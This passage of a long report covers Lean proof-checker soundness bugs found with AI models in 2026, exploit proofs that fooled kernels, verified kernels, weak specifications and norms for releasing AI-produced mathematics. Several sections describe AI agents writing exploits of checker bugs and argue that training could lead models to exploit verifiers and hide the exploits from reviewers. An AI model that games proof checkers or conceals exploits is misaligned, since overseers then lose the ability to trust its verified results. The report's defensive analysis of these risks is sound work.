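Nanoda checked the parameter too, but it had an unrelated bug in how it handled expressions that extract one component of a structured object. Because of this bug, it wrongly accepted the expression that Lean's kernel never inspected. Jeremy Chen had reported nanoda's bug, and a fix was released a week before Gopinathan's report, so an up-to-date copy of nanoda would have rejected the disproof. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but could not rule out that the model he used had seen Chen's report. Breitner suggested that both bugs were found around the same time because models strong enough to find them had just become available.

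### Other bugs found in 2026

People using AI models found several more soundness bugs in Lean that summer.

| Fix released | Fault | What would have caught an exploit |
|---|---|---|
| July 22 | The kernel accepted certain definitions containing a variable that nothing had defined | `comparator` |
| July 28 | The unchecked parameter behind the Collatz "disproof" | A current copy of nanoda, but not `comparator` with Lean's kernel alone |
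| August 21 | Whether the kernel judged two expressions equal could depend on what it had compared earlier | nanoda |
| August 21 | When the kernel tested whether an expression was a proposition, it answered "no" to some ill-formed expressions instead of rejecting them | Probably lean4lean, another independent kernel, but not nanoda |
| August 21 | A 32-bit counter could overflow and corrupt the kernel's memory, on machines with at least 18 gigabytes free | Any kernel that does not use Lean's runtime |

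Patrick Hulin found the July 22 bug with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026). Daniel Selsam of OpenAI found the three August bugs with the company's internal models and reported them. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026) records that nanoda accepted the false proof based on one of them. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) lists three more soundness bugs, so Lean's developers fixed at least eight in a month.

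Rocq had a similar year. People working with Claude found seven soundness bugs in it.

The three August bugs all need deliberately constructed input, as the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) explains. They matter to someone checking a proof from an untrusted source, but hardly at all to someone compiling their own. Lean distinguishes between honest and possibly malicious proofs. An honest author is very unlikely to produce by accident the exact input that a kernel bug requires, but a malicious author can search for it. The Lean Language Reference recommends the strictest checks for high-risk cases, such as competitions with large prizes, and an AI company announcing a solution to a famous problem has at least as much at stake.

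Models can write such exploits, since an OpenAI agent produced two different ones from a single August bug. But Breitner wrote in December that he had not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit Lean without being told to. He had seen only "publicity stunts" that made an agent look sneaky.

The security company Trail of Bits found a different kind of fault while testing GPT-5.6 as a code reviewer. Lean has a function that cuts a piece out of a string of text. By its logical definition, a piece cut at an extremely distant position is empty, but the compiled version of the function returned the whole string. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* combines the two results to show that an empty string equals a non-empty one. It then uses this contradiction to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines, which Lean marks with blue check marks.

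The kernel was not at fault. The proof used `native_decide`, which accepts the result of compiled code, so `#print axioms` listed an extra axiom. A reader who looked only at the check marks would have missed this warning and wrongly trusted the proof. Lean's developers merged a fix for the function's memory fault about three hours after the report and removed the mismatch itself five days after the report.

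### How much should a kernel do?

Lean's main defence is to keep the kernel small so that experts can examine it. This assumes that they will notice its mistakes, and that the software it relies on also works. The kernel uses that software to manage memory and do arithmetic with very large numbers. Until August, Lean's portable Linux releases included a version of the arithmetic library GMP with bugs that could, in rare cases, make Lean accept a false statement. Lean now requires a newer version of GMP, and by default its kernel rejects numbers that take up more than 128 megabytes.

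Lawrence Paulson, who created Isabelle, questioned the kernel's design in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a post on the blog Machine Logic. He acknowledged that Isabelle had also had soundness bugs and that a monstrous new one might turn up the next day. But Isabelle's kernel has no special rules for inductive types. Code outside the kernel builds each type from simpler ingredients, and the kernel checks the construction. A bug in that code may make a definition fail, but it will not make the kernel accept a false theorem.

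De Moura's postmortem attributed the Collatz bug to an error in Lean's implementation, not its underlying theory. He thought independent kernels remained a good defence because Kumar's proof had needed a separate bug in each of two programs. Lean's kernel is larger partly because Lean stores its proofs for other programs to check, and building every type from simpler ingredients can make those proofs much longer. Isabelle does not normally keep complete proofs, so it has less need to keep them short.

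The bugs of 2026 partly support Paulson's view. At least two of the eight arose in the kernel's treatment of nested types, which a design like Isabelle's would have kept outside the kernel. But the memory bug could have affected any kernel running on the same software, whatever its design. Breitner finds the theory of nested types plausible and the worries about it exaggerated, but agrees that implementing them takes complicated bookkeeping, where bugs are more likely.

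In August he released a tool, `lean-inductive-models`, that takes an approach close to Isabelle's. It rebuilds any inductive type from five basic ones and proves that the result obeys the expected rules. It catches both of the OpenAI agent's exploits.

### Independent and verified kernels

Running several kernels is useful to the extent that they have different bugs. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an attacker knows a usable bug in any given kernel, and that the kernels' bugs are unrelated. The chance of fooling two kernels is then 1%, and the chance of fooling six is one in a million. Now suppose there is also a 1% chance of a flaw that all of them share. The chance of fooling $k$ kernels becomes

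$$0.01 + 0.99\times 0.1^k,$$

which is about 2% for two kernels and just over 1% for six. After the first few kernels, nearly all the remaining risk comes from shared flaws.

Different checkers can share some flaws. Mario Carneiro's lean4lean had the Collatz bug because its treatment of inductive types is a port of the official kernel's. Nanoda is a separate program, yet it accepted one of the false proofs from August. An attacker can also design one proof around several unrelated bugs, as Kumar did. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) therefore advised users to update both Lean and nanoda. It also promised investment in further kernels. The Lean Kernel Arena, a collection of such checkers, had 36 by early December.

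Thirty-six kernels could still share a mistake in Lean's logic. To rule this out, Breitner wanted a *verified* kernel, one with a formal proof that it never accepts a proof of a false statement. Carneiro had been working towards this with lean4lean for years, but the theory was not finished. On July 30, Breitner began a different experiment with Claude. He modified nanoda so that it justified each step as a statement about sets. If it replaced one expression with another, it also had to prove that both stood for the same set. This would have guaranteed each accepted proof, but not the program as a whole. The modified checker handled a sizeable part of Mathlib but was too slow for practical use.

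His next attempt, `con-leche`, is a verified kernel, and so is a related checker called `con-ron`. Each has a formal proof, assuming set theory, that it cannot accept a false proof. Almost no mathematician would object to that assumption. But a correctness proof covers only what its statement describes, and the kernel still depends on the compiler and the computer that runs it.

### What comparator assumes

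Independent kernels are no help if the submitted code changes what the theorem says. `comparator` guards against this by holding the submission to a statement that the reader wrote. Lean's *Comparator* page lists what the guarantee depends on:

- The reader trusts every file that their own statement imports.
- The reader has not already compiled the submission, since its code could have altered the reader's statement.
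- The sandbox works, as do the operating system and hardware beneath it.
- Lean's kernel is correct. If the reader also runs nanoda, it is enough for one of the two to be correct.

Kumar's proof met the last condition's worst case, since the official kernel and the old copy of nanoda were both wrong about it.

`comparator` can also approve a useless answer if the question is badly designed. Suppose a reader wants to know whether the Riemann hypothesis is true. They leave a blank for "true" or "false" and ask for a proof that the hypothesis is equivalent to whatever goes in the blank. A solver can fill in the Riemann hypothesis itself, and `comparator` will approve the trivial proof that the hypothesis is equivalent to itself. Lean's documentation therefore calls for an additional check, possibly by a person, whenever a submission fills in blanks.

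### A wager on the next false proof

Two formal-methods specialists disagree about whether these defences will be enough, and have bet \$256 on it. One will win if, within a year of their announcement, someone posts an AI-written Lean proof that passes `comparator`, attracts the attention of at least two experienced Lean programmers, and takes them at least 48 hours to recognize as flawed. The flaw could be in the formal statement or in Lean itself. The loser will pay a charity the winner chooses.

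Both bettors expect more soundness bugs and expect some AI system to exploit one. The bettor who thinks a false proof will last 48 hours gives reinforcement learning as a reason. Training against Lean could favour exploits of its bugs, much as training against a model grader favours wrong proofs that the grader misses. It may also favour hiding the exploits from reviewers. He thinks that models already cheat in other settings and that their exploits will become harder for people to recognize.

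The other bettor reviews this kind of code for a living. He argues that tampering with Lean requires distinctive commands that a text search can often find. Experts can also examine the exported proof, which is plain data and cannot run code on their machines. For instance, when someone converts the faulty definition from Kumar's proof back into ordinary Lean code, Lean immediately reports an error. He is more worried about a small exploit buried in an enormous proof.

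The Collatz case is weak evidence for either side. Three days passed between the publication of the disproof and Gopinathan's report, but both Claude and the people who reviewed the proof could tell it was a cheat. Kumar was also trying to publicize a point about Lean, so he had no need to keep the trick hidden for long.

### The Riemann hypothesis

Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis had the features that worried the second bettor. An AI system had written most of it, it was 17 million lines long, and only one of its roughly 175,000 files contained comments. The Lean and Mathlib communities nevertheless certified it within a day, using the four questions from Xena. Their statement and Sutherland's log show which doubt each check addressed.

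| Check | Doubt that it addressed |
|---|---|
| Comparing 8,322 Mathlib files with the official copies, byte for byte | Someone could have altered the library, and with it the meaning of the zeta function |
| Passing every file through Lean's kernel a second time | The code could have recorded a theorem that the kernel never checked |
| Comparing the theorem with an isolated copy of Mathlib's statement, using two tools | The theorem could have only looked like the Riemann hypothesis |
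| nanoda, which took 28 minutes on 80 threads | The proof could have exploited a bug in the official kernel |
| lean4lean | The official kernel and nanoda could have shared a bug, as they did in August |
| `con-leche` and `con-ron` | All the unverified kernels could have been wrong, or Lean's logic could have been flawed |
| Running checkers on an exported copy of the proof | Malicious code in the source files could have interfered with the checkers |

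Lean4lean initially stopped on five files because their computations exceeded its default limit on steps. They passed once Sutherland raised the limit.

The proof used Lean 4.33.1, which had the August kernel fixes but still contained the faulty string function that Trail of Bits had exploited. Alpöge's theorems could not have depended on that fault, because they use no axioms beyond the standard three and so do not rely on compiled code.

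Outside checks also reduced the need to trust any one person's computer. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) reports that he repeated the main checks from Alpöge's published archive on servers at the University of Waterloo. He also scanned the source for anything that could introduce an unproved assumption. Both he and Sutherland ran their checks with Claude Code, a tool from the company whose model had found the proof, so an error or deception there could in principle have affected both reports. But Rubinstein published his scripts and Sutherland published the exported proof, so others can repeat the work without Claude. Elliot Arledge separately rebuilt the proof and checked it with nanoda, and other kernels written in C# and Java also accepted it.

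None of this made the argument easier to follow. Torres notes that Alpöge had explained that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Volunteers tried to shorten the code automatically. According to Jay (2026), in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, they found that the final argument makes up only 6.6% of the code and the rest builds the tools it needs. Deleting unused code could remove only about 8%, and the trimmed version never compiled.

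Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic therefore rewrote the proof with Claude. On November 25 they released a compact edition of about 76,000 lines and a more readable one of about 300,000, both proving the same five theorems as the original. The original took 21 hours to compile on a powerful cloud server. The compact edition takes one or two hours on a machine with 12 cores and 24 gigabytes of memory, if Mathlib is already built, so far more people can check it themselves.

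Rubinstein ran the compact edition through `comparator` with six kernels, and all six accepted it after five hours. He ran it without the sandbox, which his university's servers do not allow, but Sutherland ran the same check inside one and got the same result. The compact edition rewrites Alpöge's argument rather than using a new method, so it is not an independent proof. But it gave the kernels different code to check, so an exploit that depended on a detail of the original would have had to survive the rewriting.

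The theorem has a complete formal proof, but Rubinstein's guide for human readers is still conditional. The 265-page draft of November 22, which he wrote with several AI models, derives the Riemann hypothesis from thirteen numbered hypotheses that it does not fully prove.

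## What does "verified" mean for software?

Programs other than proof checkers such as `con-leche` have also been verified. To verify a program, someone writes a *specification*, a precise statement of how the program should behave, and a *model* of the program and its surroundings in the language of logic. A proof then shows that the model meets the specification.

A program depends on hardware, an operating system, libraries, usually a compiler and often a network. A proof that the program is correct relies on assumptions about these, such as that the disk returns whatever the program wrote to it. The proof therefore shows that the program meets its specification if the assumptions hold. Some assumptions will always remain, since nobody can prove that a memory chip will never fail. Engineers use the term *trusted computing base* for everything that the proof relies on but does not establish.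 This includes the specification, since a proof cannot show that the specification describes what people wanted.

### A sorting function that returns nothing

Suppose a programmer wants a function that sorts a list of numbers, and specifies only that the output must be in order:

$$y_1 \le y_2 \le \dots \le y_n.$$

If the specification for a sorting function requires only that the output be in order, a function that ignores its input and always returns an empty list meets it, because an empty list has no entries out of order. The proof is very short, and any sound kernel will accept it. The obvious repairs leave gaps too. Requiring the output to have the same length and the same distinct values as the input would still allow the function to return 1, 1, 3 for the input 3, 1, 3.

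| What the specification requires of the output | A wrong output that it allows |
|---|---|
| In order | The empty list |
| In order, and as long as the input | 0, 0, 0 |
| In order, as long as the input, and with the same values in it | 1, 1, 3 |
| In order, with each value as often as in the input | None |

The last row describes the right output, but a function that took a century to sort twenty numbers would also satisfy it.

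A theorem can also cover too few inputs. If it applies only to lists that are already sorted, a function that returns its input unchanged satisfies it. If the conditions on the input contradict each other, the theorem applies to no list, and every function satisfies it. Such a theorem is *vacuous*, like the version of Fermat's Last Theorem with $n < 0$.

### What testers found in verified systems

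CompCert is a compiler for the C programming language. Its central stages have a formal proof that the compiled program behaves as the source code specifies. A 2011 study used Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs, to compare CompCert's output with that of other compilers. It reported 325 bugs in all and found some in every compiler tested. In CompCert, six bugs made compiled programs silently give wrong answers, in one case by treating −1 as greater than 0. All six were in an early stage that had no proof.

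Two more came from the model of the processor. A certain PowerPC instruction has a 16-bit offset field that holds values from −32,768 to 32,767, but CompCert produced −44,432. The model omitted this limit on the assumption that a later tool would catch out-of-range values, which it did. Csmith's developers used about six years of processor time testing CompCert and found no wrong-code bugs in its verified central stages, though they found such bugs in those stages of every other compiler they tested.

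After CompCert gained support for 64-bit integers, Csmith found cases where CompCert stopped with an internal error, according to a reply under Regehr's *Trust, But Verify*. These errors did not contradict the correctness theorem, which covers only compilations that finish. A compiler that always stopped with an error would also satisfy the theorem, much as the empty list satisfies the first sorting specification.

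*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three research prototypes, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, and found 16 bugs. In each prototype, several servers keep copies of the same data and must keep them consistent even when messages arrive late or a server crashes.

| Where the bug was | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
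| Code that connects the verified part to the network and disk | 11 | Verdi could mistake part of a request for the whole request, and crash |
| Verification tools | 3 | Incompatible libraries could make IronFleet's tools accept incorrect programs |
| Specification | 2 | A check in a Chapar client tested a condition that was always true |
| The verified protocols | 0 | |

The other specification bug was in IronFleet. Networks sometimes deliver a request twice, and IronFleet's server ignored the second copy, but its specification did not require this. Fonseca and colleagues disabled the feature by changing seven lines, and the altered server still passed verification. If a client asked that server to add 1 to a counter, it might add 2. IronFleet's developers replied that they already knew the specification did not cover duplicate requests, and that in their view the guarantee they had claimed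 did not either. They added a comment to the code noting the omission.

One of the 11 bugs in the first row was in code that Coq generated from a verified function. If one of Verdi's servers fell more than 500,000 requests behind, the function ran out of memory while listing what the server had missed. The proof did not model memory limits.

The study covers only three prototypes, so the exact split may not generalize. But Fonseca and colleagues searched for more than eight months and looked specifically for protocol errors, which are common in mature systems without proofs. The verified parts were better, and the testers could concentrate on the few hundred lines around them.

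Firefox and Linux include code from HACL\*, a cryptographic library generated from 245,000 lines of verified source. Bhargavan (2026) reports in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* that the project found errors in its specifications twice in nine years, and that users more often found bugs in the library's approximately 1,800 lines of unverified connecting code. He also wrote that nobody had yet found a bug in the verified code of libcrux, a newer library from his company. Symbolic Software (2026) replied that it had found three, two of them in the mathematical specification. Those two count as bugs in "verified code" only if the phrase includes the specification.

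### The compression library lean-zip

In February 2026 Kim Morrison of the Lean Focused Research Organization began using Claude to translate zlib, a widely used compression library, from C into Lean. The project, lean-zip, took about 660 Claude sessions over two months, according to *My Lean 4 Experience and the Future of Software* (2026). The Lean version passed zlib's existing test suite, and Claude then proved theorems about it. The main one, quoted by de Moura (2026), in *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?*, covers every input $x$ smaller than $2^{30}$ bytes (1 GiB) and every compression level $k$:

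$$\text{decompress}(\text{compress}(x, k)) = x.$$

De Moura called the size limit an artefact of how the AI had built the proof. Slides from Lean show that by June the user could choose the limit in the theorem.

A compression library's most important job is to return a compressed file intact, but this theorem alone is a weak specification. A compressor and decompressor that both return their input unchanged would satisfy it without compressing anything. The evidence that lean-zip's output works with other zlib software came mainly from the tests. The theorem also covers only data that lean-zip compressed itself, so it guarantees nothing about how lean-zip handles damaged or malicious files.

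In slides for a March talk, *Lean* (de Moura, 2026), de Moura described the result more broadly: "Not tested. Proved. For every possible input." This description also left out the size limit. In the same slides, he acknowledged that a person still has to read a formal specification and confirm that it matches what they meant.

In April a programmer had a Claude agent attack lean-zip over a weekend. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how the agent ran the program 105,823,818 times on automatically generated inputs, many of them malformed. It found two faults:

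- *The archive reader.* A ZIP file states how much compressed data it contains. Lean-zip tried to reserve that much memory without comparing the figure with the file's real size, so a 156-byte file that claimed to hold several exabytes made it crash. No theorem covered this part of the code.
- *Lean's runtime.* This is the software that manages memory for compiled Lean programs. To store $n$ bytes it reserved $24 + n$, but a 64-bit sum starts again from 0 when it reaches $2^{64}$. With $n = 2^{64} - 1$ the sum comes to 23, so the runtime reserved a tiny space and the program could write past the end of it.

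The agent found no memory faults in lean-zip's own code. Version 4.29.1 of Lean, released on April 14, fixed the runtime.

John Regehr, one of Csmith's developers, shared the post as a case of someone finding real problems in formally verified code. Weissenbacher (2026) objected that the problems were in the archive reader and the runtime, which nobody had verified. Other defenders of Lean pointed out that the runtime is not the kernel, so the fault did not show that any proof was wrong. However, the kernel does rely on the runtime, and one of the August soundness bugs was a memory fault in the runtime. Regehr (2026) answered that people both oversell and undersell formal methods, but that he finds overselling more harmful.

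Weissenbacher was right about the theorem, which neither fault contradicts. But a user whose program crashes has no reason to care which module had a proof, and could not have learned which one did from the word "verified". The word also misled the tester, who first described everything he tested as verified code, including the archive reader, and later noted that the archive reader had no theorems.

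### An audit of 62 instructions

A claim of verification can be too broad even when it lists what it covers. In October 2025 Succinct Labs announced that it and the security firm Nethermind had verified 62 instructions of SP1 Hypercube in Lean. SP1 is a virtual processor that produces cryptographic evidence that it ran a program correctly. Gunton (2026), in *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube*, found complete and correct proofs for 51 of the 62.

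| Instructions | Claimed | Complete and correct | Problems with the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic and logic | 41 | 40 | One theorem was vacuous |
| Jumps and branches | 10 | 7 | Two had no theorem, and one theorem excluded valid inputs |
| Memory | 11 | 4 | Six proofs relied on `sorry`, and one instruction had no theorem |

Because of a copying error, the vacuous theorem required the same number to be both 0 and 1. Once the error was corrected, the intended theorem was easy to prove, so the instruction had been right. Four of the six unfinished memory proofs also had incorrect specifications, which described loading one byte for instructions that load two or four.

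The theorem that excluded valid inputs concerned a jump instruction. Under the official standard, the instruction adds two numbers to get the address of the jump and then sets the last binary digit to 0. SP1 left out the second step and crashed if the sum was odd. The theorem assumed that the sum was already a multiple of 4, which ruled out the inputs on which SP1 failed. A standard test suite found the bug, and Succinct fixed it.

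Lean's axiom report would have flagged the six proofs with `sorry`, but not the vacuous theorem or the wrong specifications. A colleague of Gunton's found those by having an AI model list the assumptions and conclusion of every theorem and compare them with the official standard.

### How good are AI-written specifications?

Models now write specifications as well as code and proofs. *Spec-Harness* (2026) gives an example in which the program should switch a letter between lower and upper case and leave other characters alone. The model's specification passed verification, but it required only that a lower-case letter become *some* capital, so a program that turned "b" into "Q" would have satisfied it. The specification also excluded valid inputs such as "+".

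*Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) tested three models, including GPT-5.5, on faulty programs. A good specification describes what the program was meant to do, so that verification fails and reveals the error. Only about a quarter of the faulty programs received a specification that was valid code and matched the requirements. In fewer cases, the specification let the faulty program pass verification.

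Those cases are the most dangerous, because the user ends up with a wrong program labelled "verified". Some of the specifications were too weak, like "the output is in order". Others were wrong because of the bug in the code. For example, given a sorting function that wrongly deletes repeated numbers, a model might specify that each number should appear only once. Specifications of this second kind accounted for more than half of these cases for every model, and for 82% with GPT-5.5. It is therefore safer to have a model write the specification from the requirements before giving it the code.

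Ordinary tests catch many of these mistakes. In *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 wrote several specifications for one program on different attempts. The program passed verification against all of them, but tests showed that some were wrong. *ATLAS* (2025) describes a more direct check, which replaces the right output with a wrong one and tests whether the specification still allows it. For the input 3, 1, 3, changing the sorted output from 1, 3, 3 to 1, 3, 4 would show that it is not enough to require the output to be in order.

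One can also alter the program, as Fonseca and colleagues did with IronFleet. *MutDafny* (2025) automates this for programs in Dafny, the language in which IronFleet's authors wrote their proofs. Researchers often report the result as a score:

$$\frac{\text{faulty versions that fail verification}}{\text{all faulty versions tried}}.$$

The score depends on which faults someone tries. If every faulty version puts the numbers in the wrong order, the specification "the output is in order" scores 100%, even though it still accepts the function that returns an empty list. *DafnyCert* (2026) calls an earlier score of this kind a heuristic, and instead produces certificates about a specification's strength that others can recheck.

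Benchmarks for AI-written verified code have weak specifications. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) reports 49 definitions that contain `sorry` in one set of 62 Lean tasks and 3 in another set of 676. If a specification relies on such a definition, a proof may establish almost nothing about the intended program.

### What a claim of "verified" must name

The developers of seL4, a small operating-system kernel that keeps programs from interfering with one another, publish a list of what their proofs take for granted. (An operating system's kernel is its core, and has nothing to do with a proof assistant's kernel.) The proofs reach down to the C code, and on some processors to the compiled program, so there the compiler is not on the list. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* includes the following:

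| Part | What the proofs assume |
|---|---|
| Assembly code | About 340 lines, on ARM processors, are correct |
| Start-up code | About 1,200 lines leave the kernel in the right initial state |
| Hardware | It works as the model predicts, and nobody has tampered with it |
| Cache management | The unproved code handles it correctly |
| Virtual memory | The developers identified every condition they needed to prove |
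| Devices that access memory directly | There are none, or they behave properly |
| Hidden channels, for the proof that secrets do not leak | The model includes every channel through which information can escape |

The developers acknowledge that the last assumption is false. Their proof covers the kernel's storage but not its timing, so a program might still learn a secret by measuring how long an operation takes. They also warn that the virtual-memory part leaves room for human error. The list gives line counts, so a reviewer can see how much code to read by hand.

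Users also need to check that the proofs apply to their copy. Andronick points out in *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean?* that someone who downloads seL4 does not necessarily get a verified kernel, because the proofs cover only some configurations. Gunton likewise asks developers to record exact versions, because the SP1 proofs did not specify which version they covered.

A claim that a program is "verified" must specify the version, the property proved, the assumptions and the parts left unproved. For lean-zip in April 2026, an accurate claim would have been: "Lean has checked a proof that, for inputs under 1 GiB, compressing data with this version and then decompressing it returns the original. The proof assumes that Lean's compiler and runtime work correctly, and it does not cover the archive reader."

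## What should be reported when AI-produced mathematics is released?

For most of 2026, AI companies announced mathematical results in whatever form they liked. On September 11, twenty-five Fields Medalists complained in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026) that companies often rush to announce solutions, leaving no time for a proper write-up or for citing earlier work. They did not propose rules for checking or labelling results.

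Ten days later OpenAI announced that a model it had begun training on August 28 had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems. The announcement, *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, gave no details of these results, so nobody outside the company could check them. It also introduced the advisory group of that name (AGMAI), nine mathematicians who work under the auspices of the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton.

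OpenAI had approached some of the nine about joining an external advisory board. They set up an independent group instead, according to AGMAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, and they take no payment. The group has no power over any company. In *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, Hairer (2026) thought AI companies might ignore its advice or use it for publicity, but that mathematicians could hardly complain about bad releases if they refused to explain how to do better.

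### The Advisory Group's recommendations

AGMAI asked mathematicians how a company should release AI-produced mathematics and received more than 600 replies. It published its advice, *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics*, on September 29, 2026. A "clear plurality" of respondents supported the recommendations, so supporters may have been fewer than half.

AGMAI starts from the traditional norm that a paper's authors understand its argument, have checked it themselves and take full responsibility for it. If a mathematician fully understands an AI-generated paper, AGMAI recommends that this norm apply unchanged and that the mathematician post the paper as a preprint, submit it to a journal and give talks about it.

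AGMAI proposes different rules for papers that nobody understands yet. The company should formalize each proof as far as possible and supply a challenge file for `comparator`, so that others can confirm which statement the code proves. If this would take too long, the company should state how much of the proof is formal, for example everything apart from some accepted standard results. It should put the papers in a repository that no AI company controls, where each paper has a permanent identifier and every later change is recorded. It must also make sure that people come to understand the papers, and help pay for that work, while existing nonprofit institutions decide how to spend the money.

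Some of the rules would have prevented earlier failures. A company has to cite the papers that first introduced the ideas in a proof, even if its model found those ideas independently. Under that rule, OpenAI would have had to cite the papers in which GPT-5 had found the solutions when it announced results on ten Erdős problems in October 2025. A company that releases many results at once must also report how many comparable problems its model failed to solve, which OpenAI had not done for its ten results in August.

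However, the release rules for papers that nobody understands do not require anyone to have read an unformalized proof. A company could follow all of them and still publish the paper on abelian eightfolds with its wrong sign, as long as it disclosed that the proof had not been formalized.

### What OpenAI did a week later

OpenAI released its 722 manuscripts on October 6. It said it had "drawn on" AGMAI's advice, which is weaker than saying it had followed the advice.

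| AGMAI's recommendation | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Formalize proofs as far as possible | Supplied complete Lean proofs for about 42% of the 372 results, and promised more |
| Use a repository that no AI company controls | Used its own GitHub repository, and said it was looking into community-hosted ones |
| Record revisions | Published a revision protocol and a public history of changes |
| Name the model | Called it "an internal frontier model" |
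| Publish the prompts and a summary of the reasoning | Did so for ten results |
| Report time and cost | Gave estimates in terms of ChatGPT Pro use |
| Report failed attempts | Disclosed that the model had tried about 4,000 problems |
| Cite earlier work and write readable papers | Promised to do better in future releases |
| Support human understanding | Promised to fund workshops, conferences and special programmes |
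| Stop testing advanced problems on proprietary models | Declined |

AGMAI's recommendations begin with the last request. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) presents the request alongside OpenAI's reply that testing internal models helps it develop tools for mathematics and other sciences. The request concerns how a company obtains results, so refusing it did not make the proofs less reliable, but it did leave mathematicians unable to examine the system that wrote them.

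Ten sets of prompts cover under 3% of the 372 results. Leech and colleagues also objected to OpenAI calling its compressed summaries "reasoning traces". A missing prompt can hide how much of the idea came from a person, although it does not affect whether the proof is correct.

The number of failed attempts was more informative. OpenAI had earlier reported a success rate of 45%, but the October figures give a rate of about 9%. The two sets of problems may have differed in difficulty, so AGMAI also wants companies to explain how they chose their problems.

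OpenAI's biggest reporting failure concerned the link between papers and code. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) found in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* that many of OpenAI's papers diverged from their Lean versions "in subtle or significant ways". AGMAI had suggested machine-readable notes linking each part of the code to the corresponding part of the paper. With such notes, readers of the paper on Lech's conjecture could have seen that its headline Lean theorem was only a corollary.

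The next day, readers could see from the public history that OpenAI had withdrawn three papers, but anyone who read them before then had no such warning.

### Disclosure and responsibility

The other main proposals mostly concern papers with human authors. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026) addresses the whole profession. The International Mathematical Union has endorsed the June 2 declaration, and more than 2,600 people have signed it. It asks authors to include a section disclosing the tools and computing resources they used, and to provide formal proofs "where feasible and appropriate". Under the declaration, human authors remain entirely responsible for correctness, and authors who cannot trace where an AI system's ideas came from should say so in the paper.

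Alper and colleagues also want mathematical societies to hold AI-produced results to standards that fit their particular risks. A society might require a human description of the central arguments, formal verification or a review by outsiders before submission. They want this because AI proofs are prone to subtle errors that are hard to spot, as Scientific American's *Mathematicians sign declaration to rein in AI use* explains. They warn that mistakes in translating between code and prose can make formal proofs misleading too.

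The declaration states that press releases and blog posts cannot replace peer review. An outside reviewer who knew the literature would probably have stopped the claim about the ten Erdős problems. The declaration would have helped less with OpenAI's October manuscripts, because it relies on a human author who can vouch for the proof.

Many journals already require authors to report which models they used and for what, and many refuse to accept a model as a coauthor because it cannot take responsibility, according to *Use of AI in mathematical research* (Etingof, 2026). The computer science section of arXiv, the main preprint server, began rejecting review articles and position papers in 2025 because language models had made them too easy to write. Timothy Chow mentioned the policy in *Discussion* (Buzzard, 2025), a thread on the Lean community's forum, and added that proof assistants could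 not help with this problem.

Under these rules, a reader learns where a proof came from, but not how well anyone has checked it. Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis and OpenAI's withdrawn paper on eightfolds could both have carried the disclosure "an AI model found this proof".

Pavel Etingof, a mathematician at MIT, wrote his guide in May 2026 for students and other beginners. He tells them to check every step of an AI-generated argument, rewrite it themselves and be able to explain it on the spot. If a model produces an apparent solution to an open question, he suggests giving the proof to a second model with a sceptical prompt before spending time on it. Students still have to check the proof if the second model finds no errors, because models can share training data and make the same mistakes. He also says in a footnote that members of a research group may share unchecked AI output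 only if everyone knows it is unchecked, which is one of the few rules in these documents that directly concern epistemic status.

The guide also has a section on Lean, written by Andrew Sutherland, who later kept the log of checks on Alpöge's proof. He points out that students have to make sure the model has formalized the statement they care about.

In October 2026, 32 mathematicians from universities, government and industry met at Harvard for two days. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) recommends that formal proof "supplement existing mathematical practice", with subject experts in charge of the libraries. The participants suggested that large teams state who did what, including who validated the results. If a team does not divide its roles clearly, its members should together understand the paper in detail and answer for its claims, whether or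 not a proof assistant or a model has checked it.

Naming the people who checked the mathematics would help readers. In First Proof's February round, OpenAI consulted experts before announcing six solutions, one of which was wrong. Naming those experts would have shown readers whether anyone with the right expertise had read that solution, though it would not have prevented the error.

### What Lean users ask for

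Lean users had already begun to discuss what a formal proof needs before others can trust it. By December 2025 amateurs and professionals alike were using language models to turn prose proofs into Lean code. Rute (2025), in *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*, argued that the community had no clear standard for judging such code and made several suggestions:

- The code has to compile, which AI-written code often does not.
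- Authors should add very few axioms, because each one "makes the proof twice as hard to trust".
- Famous open problems should have challenge files, preferably ones that use only Mathlib's definitions.
- `comparator` should undergo thorough testing before anyone really needs it.

Failures of this kind had already happened. In April 2025 a forum member noticed that some proofs published with DeepSeek-Prover V2, a Chinese theorem-proving model, were invalid. When a search command failed in an old version of Lean, it sometimes filled the gap in the proof with `sorry` without warning. Running `#print axioms` would have exposed the `sorry`.

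Chow thought that famous conjectures and ordinary theorems needed separate treatment. Experts can agree on a formal statement of a famous conjecture before anyone proves it. A referee checking an ordinary theorem in a preprint has to compare the code with the prose, which Chow considered very hard for the average referee even when the author is honest. He suggested setting that problem aside for now. Elliot Glazer, another participant, thought the best available advice for such a referee was probably "consult a Lean expert".

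Glazer also imagined a website where anyone could submit a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis and learn whether it was valid. He suggested starting with a less famous problem, but Mathlib lacked the definitions needed to state many such problems. Joseph Myers noted in the same discussion that Formal Conjectures, Google DeepMind's collection of open problems stated in Lean, relied on more than 4,000 lines of material missing from Mathlib.

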